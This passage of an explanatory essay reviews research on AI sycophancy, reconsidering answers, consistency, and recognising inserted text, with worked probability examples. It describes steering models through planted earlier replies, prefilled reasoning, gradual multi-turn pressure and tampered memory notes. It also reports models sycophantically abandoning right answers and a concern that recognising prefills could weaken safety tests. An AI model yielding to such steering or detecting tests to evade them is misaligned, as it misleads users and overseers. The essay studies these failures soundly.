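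*Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) counted both the right answers that models gave up and the wrong answers they fixed. Lee asked four small open models multiple-choice questions, challenged every answer without giving a reason, and let the models write a reply before answering again. The results depended on how long the reply could be. With at most 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B gave up 8.4 percent of its right answers on a general-knowledge test and fixed 12.3 percent of its wrong ones. With up to 1,024 tokens, it gave up 13.6 percent and fixed 43.2 percent.

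Whether such rates raise accuracy depends on how many answers were right to begin with. If a is the initial accuracy, c the share of wrong answers the model fixes and k the share of right answers it gives up, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

Qwen3-4B started at 66 percent, so with long replies its accuracy changed by 0.34 × 43.2 − 0.66 × 13.6, a gain of 5.7 points. With short replies it lost 1.3 points. Setting the formula to zero shows that a challenge helps only if the initial accuracy is below

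c / (c + k)

For Qwen3-4B with long replies, this threshold is 76 percent. A model that had the same two rates but started at 90 percent accuracy would lose about 8 points. But the rates vary with the questions. On an easier science test, Qwen3-4B changed only 3.6 percent of its right answers to wrong ones, and the threshold rose to 93 percent.

These gains may have come from the chance to reason rather than from the challenge itself. In Lee's experiment, the models had to choose their first answer without any reasoning and could work through the question only when they replied to the challenge. An ordinary request to reason step by step might have helped just as much.

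Larger models differ in what they do when challenged. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and compared each reply with one from the same conversation without the challenge. In one task, the models followed a simple program for many rounds and judged whether a number in it had passed a threshold. When a user mildly questioned its answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers far more often than right ones, by 65 percentage points. It usually did so by redoing the arithmetic. It wrote out calculations in 15 percent of its replies without pressure, and in 70 to 91 percent under most of the polite forms of pressure.

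When a user stated the opposite view, Claude Haiku 4.5 often deferred to the user. It gave up right answers 16.5 percentage points more often than wrong ones, and it switched sides in 98 percent of replies without written calculations. A simple count of changed answers would not distinguish these reversals from Sonnet's corrections.

A model's response also depends on whether the user names another answer. On questions about whether an action was morally wrong, GPT-5-mini shifted by 38 points when the user stated the opposite opinion, but by only 5 when the user questioned its verdict without offering another. Haiku was more sensitive to the questioning. Across ten of the models, susceptibility to one kind of pressure was almost unrelated to susceptibility to the other, though this separation shrank when the researchers asked for a yes or no as the final answer.

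### Repeated pressure

A user who objects once will probably object again, so later objections add little evidence unless they include new reasons. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026), nine reasoning models faced eight rounds of pressure on each question they had answered correctly. Eight of them were more consistent than GPT-4o, an older model without this training, though the differences were modest. The models varied widely in how many right answers they kept through all eight rounds:

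| Model | Right at the start | Never given up | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 621 | 591 | 95% |
| GPT-5.1 | 578 | 545 | 94% |
| GPT-5.2 | 576 | 500 | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 640 | 537 | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 643 | 383 | 60% |
| Claude 4.5 | 664 | 317 | 48% |

Claude 4.5 gave the most correct answers at first but kept the smallest share of them. It later recovered about half of the ones it gave up. Finding the correct answer and sticking with it therefore seem to be different abilities.

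Li and colleagues applied pressure only to correct answers, so a model that never changed its answer would have scored perfectly. Most of these reasoning models resisted unfounded pressure well, but the study didn't test whether they would correct a mistake under the same pressure.

### Do models defend the answers they are surest of?

*Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* proposes a minimum standard called belief-consistency, under which a model should not, on average, defer more often when its confidence is high than when it is low. A model can meet this standard whether it defers often or rarely overall.

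In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) told seven models that their answers were wrong and recorded whether they kept them. They sorted each model's answers into ten bands by confidence and calculated the rank correlation between a band's confidence and the share of its answers that the model kept. A correlation of 1 means that the share rose with each step up in confidence, and −1 means that it fell with each step.

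Pal and colleagues stress that models sometimes give up answers they are sure of and defend doubtful ones. But every model's average score was positive, meaning that it tended to yield more readily when it was less confident. GPT-4o mini scored 0.88, GPT-4o 0.84, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.56 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. On graduate-level science questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.17, so its willingness to yield had little to do with its confidence.

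The result depends heavily on how one measures confidence. Llama 3.1 8B's score averaged 0.04 when the researchers asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". Its score averaged 0.59 when they used the share of fresh answers that agreed with its original one. The score also doesn't measure how much more often a model keeps its confident answers than its less confident ones. A model that kept 50 percent of its least confident answers and 51 percent of its most confident ones could still score 1 if the rates in between rose steadily.

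Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, provide the missing sizes. They asked each question 50 or 100 times and called a model certain if it chose the same option every time. A user then suggested a new option, which was always wrong. GPT-5.4 switched to it at these rates:

| Questions | When certain | When not certain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Economics | 5.5% | 21.9% |
| Business | 13.9% | 29.9% |
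| Medical treatment | 9.8% | 16.3% |
| Medical diagnosis | 16.6% | 18.1% |

The average rate for economics across all seven models rose from 10.1 to 37.6 percent. Models therefore tend to yield more when they are unsure, which is reasonable, but they also yield when their answers never vary across runs. Guo and colleagues call this second behavior pure sycophancy. That label may be too harsh, since a model can repeat the same mistake in every run, so some willingness to doubt a unanimous answer is sensible.

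Huang and Zhang found a similar pattern with moral questions. A mild challenge moved models about 37 points more on questions where their answers varied than on questions they always answered the same way. But most questions were of the consistently answered kind, so these still accounted for about half of the total effect in the models most easily swayed by a stated opinion.

### Responding to new evidence

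The easiest way to make a model resist unfounded objections is to make it resist all objections, including valid ones. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested how often models adopted an answer suggested by a user or by a more credible source, such as an expert or a textbook. The suggestion corrected a mistake in half of the cases and was wrong in the rest.

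| Model | Adopted the user's answer | Adopted the credible source's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

A test of sycophancy alone would favor Opus 5, but it could have accepted at most about half of the credible source's corrections. Sonnet 5 must have accepted at least 96 percent of the source's wrong answers. That may have been reasonable if it had good grounds to trust the source, but it also means the model can be misled by any source that merely looks credible. Prompts meant to reduce sycophancy also made models less responsive to credible sources.

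Arguments can also mislead models. *Who Flips?* (2026) gave seven models a coherent argument for a wrong option after they had answered correctly, and they switched in 17.5 to 97.3 percent of cases. Attributing the argument to the model itself raised the rate by an average of 7 percentage points.

For factual questions, the content of a message matters more than whether it expresses doubt. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, tested 81 wrong answers that a small Qwen model had repeated when asked again. The model corrected two of them when the questioning continued and none when asked in a new conversation. When given the correct answer, it corrected 75 to 95 percent, depending on the wording. In a related test, several small models corrected 67 to 76 percent of such errors when given one retrieved sentence that contained the answer, but hardly any when the sentence didn't contain it.

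The models also adopted plausible wrong answers, so these repairs don't show that the models recognized the truth. Sentences without the answer could make one model give up as many as 70 percent of its right answers. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, found a milder version of this problem in GPT-4o. An irrelevant passage, which should have had no effect, lowered its average stated confidence on science questions from 0.93 to 0.86.

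### When a second look pays

Letting a model revise freely and blocking only the harmful changes would be useful but difficult. As Hu points out in *One Axis, No Brake*, a revision can do harm only if the original answer was right, so a filter for harmful revisions has to identify which original answers were right. In Hu's experiments, models could change their answers after seeing that several others disagreed with them. The best available signals of whether the original answer was right scored between 0.64 and 0.89, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A filter based on confidence could stop about 95 percent of harmful revisions only by blocking most of the helpful ones too.

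Lee found the same limit when editing a model's internal activity. In tests without room for reasoning, one edit stopped Qwen3-4B from abandoning any right answers, but it also cut the share of wrong answers the model fixed from 13.8 to 1.5 percent. Applying such edits selectively would have raised accuracy by 6.9 points if the choice could have been based on which first answers were right, but it raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points when based on the model's own signals.

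The alternative is to improve the second look. When a model has answered a mathematics question immediately, asking it to write out the steps gives it a method it hadn't used. When it has proposed a solution to a logic puzzle, it can test the solution by substituting the values into the formula. When it has forgotten a date, it needs to search, because it has nothing to calculate the date from. The agent that blamed the cache should also run the program with the cache switched off when a user asks, without giving a reason, whether it is sure.

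## Is consistency within a conversation a virtue or a vulnerability?

When a model changes an earlier answer, it contradicts something the user may already have acted on. Suppose a user asks for ten program files, one at a time, and each file has to store dates. The dates can start with the day or the year, as long as every file uses the same order. If the model chose independently for each file and put the year first 90 percent of the time, all ten files would match only about 35 percent of the time. Otherwise the program would fail, even though each file would be fine by itself.

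Reconsidering the format before every file would also waste work. If the agent changed it at the ninth file, it would have to rewrite the eight finished ones, and the new format would be no better than the old. The agent should therefore keep its first choice, even if that choice was arbitrary.

Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, tested how consistently OpenAI's models of the time answered questions that have more than one correct answer. They asked the models to continue ambiguous number sequences, such as 1, 2, 4, which could continue with 8 if each number doubles or with 7 if the steps grow by one. Average consistency across contexts ranged from 67 to 82 percent, far above chance. More capable models were more consistent, although they had no specific training for this. But the models usually gave the alternative answers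 substantial probability as well, and their assessments of their own consistency were poor.

### Contradictions as signs of error

When a question has one right answer, a contradiction shows an error. *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium* (Betz and Richardson, 2022) gives the example of XLM-RoBERTa, an early language model that judged Warsaw to be north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris, and Paris north of Warsaw. Someone who knows no geography can tell that at least one of these claims is false.

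Betz and Richardson show that a model can pick up such contradictions from authors who never contradict themselves. Suppose three authors rank the cities from north to south:

| Author | Ranking |
| --- | --- |
| First | Warsaw, Berlin, Paris |
| Second | Berlin, Paris, Warsaw |
| Third | Paris, Warsaw, Berlin |

Two of the three put Warsaw north of Berlin, two put Berlin north of Paris, and two put Paris north of Warsaw. A model that sides with the majority on each sentence will therefore contradict itself.

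Their remedy is based on reflective equilibrium, a method of justifying beliefs by adjusting them to one another, which the philosophers Nelson Goodman and John Rawls introduced. The researchers prompted a small model with a few sentences it tended to consider true, had it write out what followed from them, and trained it on the result, repeating this many times. Contradictions became much less common, and the model's beliefs eventually settled. It sometimes wrote claims that it disbelieved at the time, which suggests that it was revising its beliefs by working out their consequences. The models could use only a simple artificial language for describing how things are ordered, so it is unclear whether contradictions in large models have the same cause or the same remedy.

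Unlike conditionalization, this kind of revision doesn't need new evidence. When two of its judgments conflict, a model may give up either one, and the earlier one has no advantage from having come first.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose making consistency a general aim of training. They call this self-consistency, but they mean any agreement that should hold between a model's responses, not self-consistency sampling. Standard training scores each response separately. If one user asks a model to confirm that the flavoring MSG is harmful and another asks it to confirm that MSG is safe, the model may agree with both, and each reply may look acceptable to someone who sees only that one. Pres and colleagues would score the two replies together:

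φ = 0 if the replies are consistent, and −1 if they are not

Training could then maximize

usual training objective + λ × average φ

where λ determines how much consistency counts. If a model contradicts itself on 30 out of 100 such pairs, its average φ is −0.3.

Pres and colleagues apply the same idea to a model's descriptions of itself. Suppose a model states that it gets 70 percent of math questions right, but it actually gets 50 percent. A developer could train it to state the lower figure or try to raise its accuracy to match the description. They call the second approach self-alignment. In one method of this kind, a model grades its own summaries and then learns to write summaries it would grade more highly. This works only if good summaries are easier to recognize than to write.

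### Consistent and wrong

A model that gave both users the same answer about MSG would get the best possible φ, even if that answer was false. So would a model that never committed to anything. Pres and colleagues acknowledge the risk of noncommittal answers and recommend also rewarding helpful and specific ones. They accept that training for consistency could make models too rigid, and they do not ask for perfect consistency.

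The claims about the three cities show how little consistency can establish. Berlin is in fact slightly north of Warsaw, and Paris is well south of both, so two of XLM-RoBERTa's three claims were false. Reversing any one claim removes the contradiction:

| Claim reversed | Resulting order, north to south | False claims remaining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paris is north of Warsaw | Warsaw, Berlin, Paris | 1 |
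| Warsaw is north of Berlin | Berlin, Paris, Warsaw | 1 |
| Berlin is north of Paris | Paris, Warsaw, Berlin | 3 |

None of these repairs produces the true order, and the last one gets it exactly backward. Nothing in the three claims shows which repair is best, so a model would have to consult a map. Similarly, Pres and colleagues note that checking a model's stated accuracy requires an outside source of right answers.

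Consistency can also hide errors. A user who asks the same question twice and gets different answers knows to check them. If the model instead copies a wrong first answer, the user gets no warning.

### Who wrote the earlier text?

If a model sticks to its earlier replies, anyone who can write or edit those replies can steer it, as the experiment with planted math solutions showed. Someone can also exploit this tendency by manipulating the model gradually over many turns.

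Models would be harder to steer this way if they could tell their own words from inserted ones. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a 2025 Anthropic paper, reports that they sometimes can. The researchers showed a model a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but forced it to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread." When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident.

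In a second version, the researchers added the pattern for "bread" to the model's internal activity just before the forced answer. The model tended to accept the word as its own, and made up a reason for having thought of it. Adding the pattern after the answer did not have a similar effect. The model therefore seems to check an answer against its internal activity from before the answer. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed this most strongly. The paper describes such abilities in general as highly unreliable.

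In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Wang, Mahajan and colleagues tested newer models on longer passages. They asked about harmless preferences, such as indie games or blockbusters, and kept only the questions that a model answered the same way in seven wordings. They then inserted text favoring the other option into the model's reasoning, the start of its reply or an earlier turn, and asked the model whether someone else had written any of the text attributed to it.

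Claude Opus 4.5 never disowned its own text in this test, but it recognized only 9 to 35 percent of the insertions. It did best with altered reasoning and worst with a complete earlier reply, which is the case most like an ordinary conversation. Suppose that one earlier reply in ten comes from someone else, and a model recognizes 9 percent of these without ever disowning its own. The chance that a reply it accepts is foreign is then

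0.1 × 0.91 / (0.1 × 0.91 + 0.9) = 0.092

This is barely lower than the original 10 percent, so the model's acceptance of a reply is almost no evidence that it wrote the reply. Other ways of asking worked much better, and the best raised Opus 4.5's recognition of altered reasoning to 95 percent. Warning models about insertions beforehand also helped, but it made them more likely to deny writing text that was their own.

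Models often returned to their usual preference without recognizing the insertion. Opus 4.5 did this in 28 percent of cases when the researchers had inserted an earlier reply. When the researchers had written the start of its current reply, it recognized the insertion but still went along with it in 28 percent of cases. An unfamiliar style mainly helped models recognize foreign text, while a conflict with their own preferences mainly led them to resist it. A stable preference can therefore protect a model that cannot tell who wrote the text. This protection may not extend to the result of a test that the model ran an hour ago, because the model cannot reconstruct that result from its preferences.

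When judging whether work in records of long coding tasks was their own, models relied on misleading clues. GPT-5.2 and some Gemini models were more likely to claim work as their own if it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful work. Hidden formatting tags that the testing software had accidentally added also influenced the answers. When models only had to continue an altered conversation, they almost never mentioned the alteration, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did so unprompted.

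Better recognition would also make some safety tests less reliable. Developers sometimes write the beginning of a harmful action as if the model had written it, to see whether the model will continue. When Wang and colleagues questioned Opus 4.5 after tests of this kind, it disowned the earlier messages in 88 percent of cases. If a model stops because it knows it didn't begin the harmful action, developers may overestimate how readily it would stop one it had begun itself. But the researchers had no comparable examples of harmful actions that Opus 4.5 had begun, so it may have been disowning the behavior rather than recognizing that someone else had written the messages.

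### Stored notes

Notes from an earlier session are probably harder to authenticate than an earlier reply. When a model answers "bread," the sentence that prompted it is still in the context, so the model can work out what it would have said. A memory file usually lacks the text that led to each entry. An agent can still check whether an entry is plausible, but a false one may be plausible too. A false entry can also do more damage than a false statement in one conversation, because every later session may act on it and write new notes that agree with it.

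Even the possibility of tampering makes notes less useful as evidence. In the earlier example of a fault in either the cache or the network code, the agent started from even odds, and its own 80 percent reliable note justified a credence of 0.8 in the cache. But suppose there is a 10 percent chance that someone has altered the file so that it blames the cache regardless of the truth. The probability of finding such a note is then

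- 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.82 if the fault is in the cache
- 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.28 if the fault is in the network code

The agent's credence in the cache should be 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.28), or about 0.75. If the chance of tampering were 50 percent, its credence should be 0.60. Like the traveler to Shangri-La, the agent has less reason to trust its record when tampering is possible, even if nobody has touched it. A developer can reduce this doubt by having separate software record who wrote each entry and when.

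In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, and addressed stored information. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German technology site, a model should not use information from memory "merely because it is available." The model should weigh the benefit against the risk that the information is outdated or misread, and distinguish what a user said from what it inferred. For example, a note that a user prefers short replies might record a standing request, a request about one email or the model's own guess.

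The Model Spec also gives the example of an agent that pays bills automatically. If the bank details on a bill have changed, the agent should ask before paying. Asking protects the user whether the supplier has switched banks or someone is attempting fraud, and the agent doesn't have to work out which.

### Conclusions, values and promises

A factual conclusion should last only as long as the evidence supports it. Values need more stability, because people rely on a model to behave decently in conversations nobody anticipated. Wang and colleagues describe a transcript that showed the assistant boasting about committing fraud. When asked to continue, Opus 4.5 refused and wrote that it would not actually say such things. It contradicted the transcript but kept to its usual values. If it had tried to match its apparent past behavior, whoever wrote the transcript would have chosen its values.

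Anthropic sets out the values it wants its models to have in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which it also uses in training. The document generally favors good judgment over strict rules, but it supports firm rules where their absence would create "exploitable incentives for manipulation." If a clever enough argument could persuade Claude to do anything, people would have a reason to keep trying new arguments. Claude should therefore keep to a few absolute limits even if it has become convinced that ethics requires it to cross them. In principle, it could admit that it has no answer to an argument and still refuse to act on it, so keeping to these limits doesn't require Claude to refuse to revise its beliefs.

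Steadiness preserves bad values as well as good ones. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that training may give Claude harmful values or mistaken views, so they want people to be able to find and correct these faults. They also want Claude not to undermine this oversight, even when it is confident in its reasoning. They expect parts of the constitution to look misguided later and intend to revise it. Claude's values should therefore withstand pressure from someone in a conversation but remain open to correction by the people responsible for overseeing it.

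OpenAI makes a similar demand. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the revised Model Spec requires models to support correction and shutdown, and to report any signs that they are misaligned. Mowshowitz observes, however, that OpenAI's document relies on principles and rules of action, while Anthropic's emphasizes character.

An agent has a different reason to keep a promise, which is that someone has planned around it. Suppose an agent tells a colleague that it will not change the layout of a database before Friday, and on Wednesday it finds a better layout. It should change its opinion about the best layout immediately, but keep the old layout until Friday or ask the colleague to release it from the promise. If the old layout turns out to be destroying data, the agent should tell the colleague at once. Who wrote the original message matters less here, because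 the colleague has planned around the promise even if a developer's software made it in the agent's name.

Van Fraassen compares opinions to commitments, but the kind of commitment he had in mind allows people to change their minds for good reasons. His comparison therefore doesn't imply that a conclusion should be as hard to abandon as a promise.

### Correcting an earlier statement

A model that corrects itself without saying so can leave the user relying on its earlier mistake. Suppose a model gives an interest rate of 5 percent, and the user builds a spreadsheet around it. Six replies later, the model switches to the correct rate, 4 percent, without mentioning the change. The new reply is right, but the spreadsheet is still wrong, and the user has no reason to check it. If the model points out the change, the user can fix the spreadsheet, and the model doesn't have to repeat a mistake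 to stay consistent.

OpenAI's stated values support this. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty, in the revised document, means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, and that care includes doing work people can rely on. A model that replaced the interest rate without saying so would fall short of both values.

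When the user made the earlier decision, the model should let the user decide whether to change it. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI wants its models to point out consequences that a user may have overlooked, but not to treat a prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. If a user has approved a plan and the model later finds a flaw in it, the model should explain the flaw and ask whether to change the plan, rather than switch to one it expects the user to prefer.

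Anthropic and OpenAI both present these standards as goals that their models do not always meet. Askell and colleagues write that Claude's behavior may differ from the constitution, and KIberblick quotes OpenAI's admission that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec."
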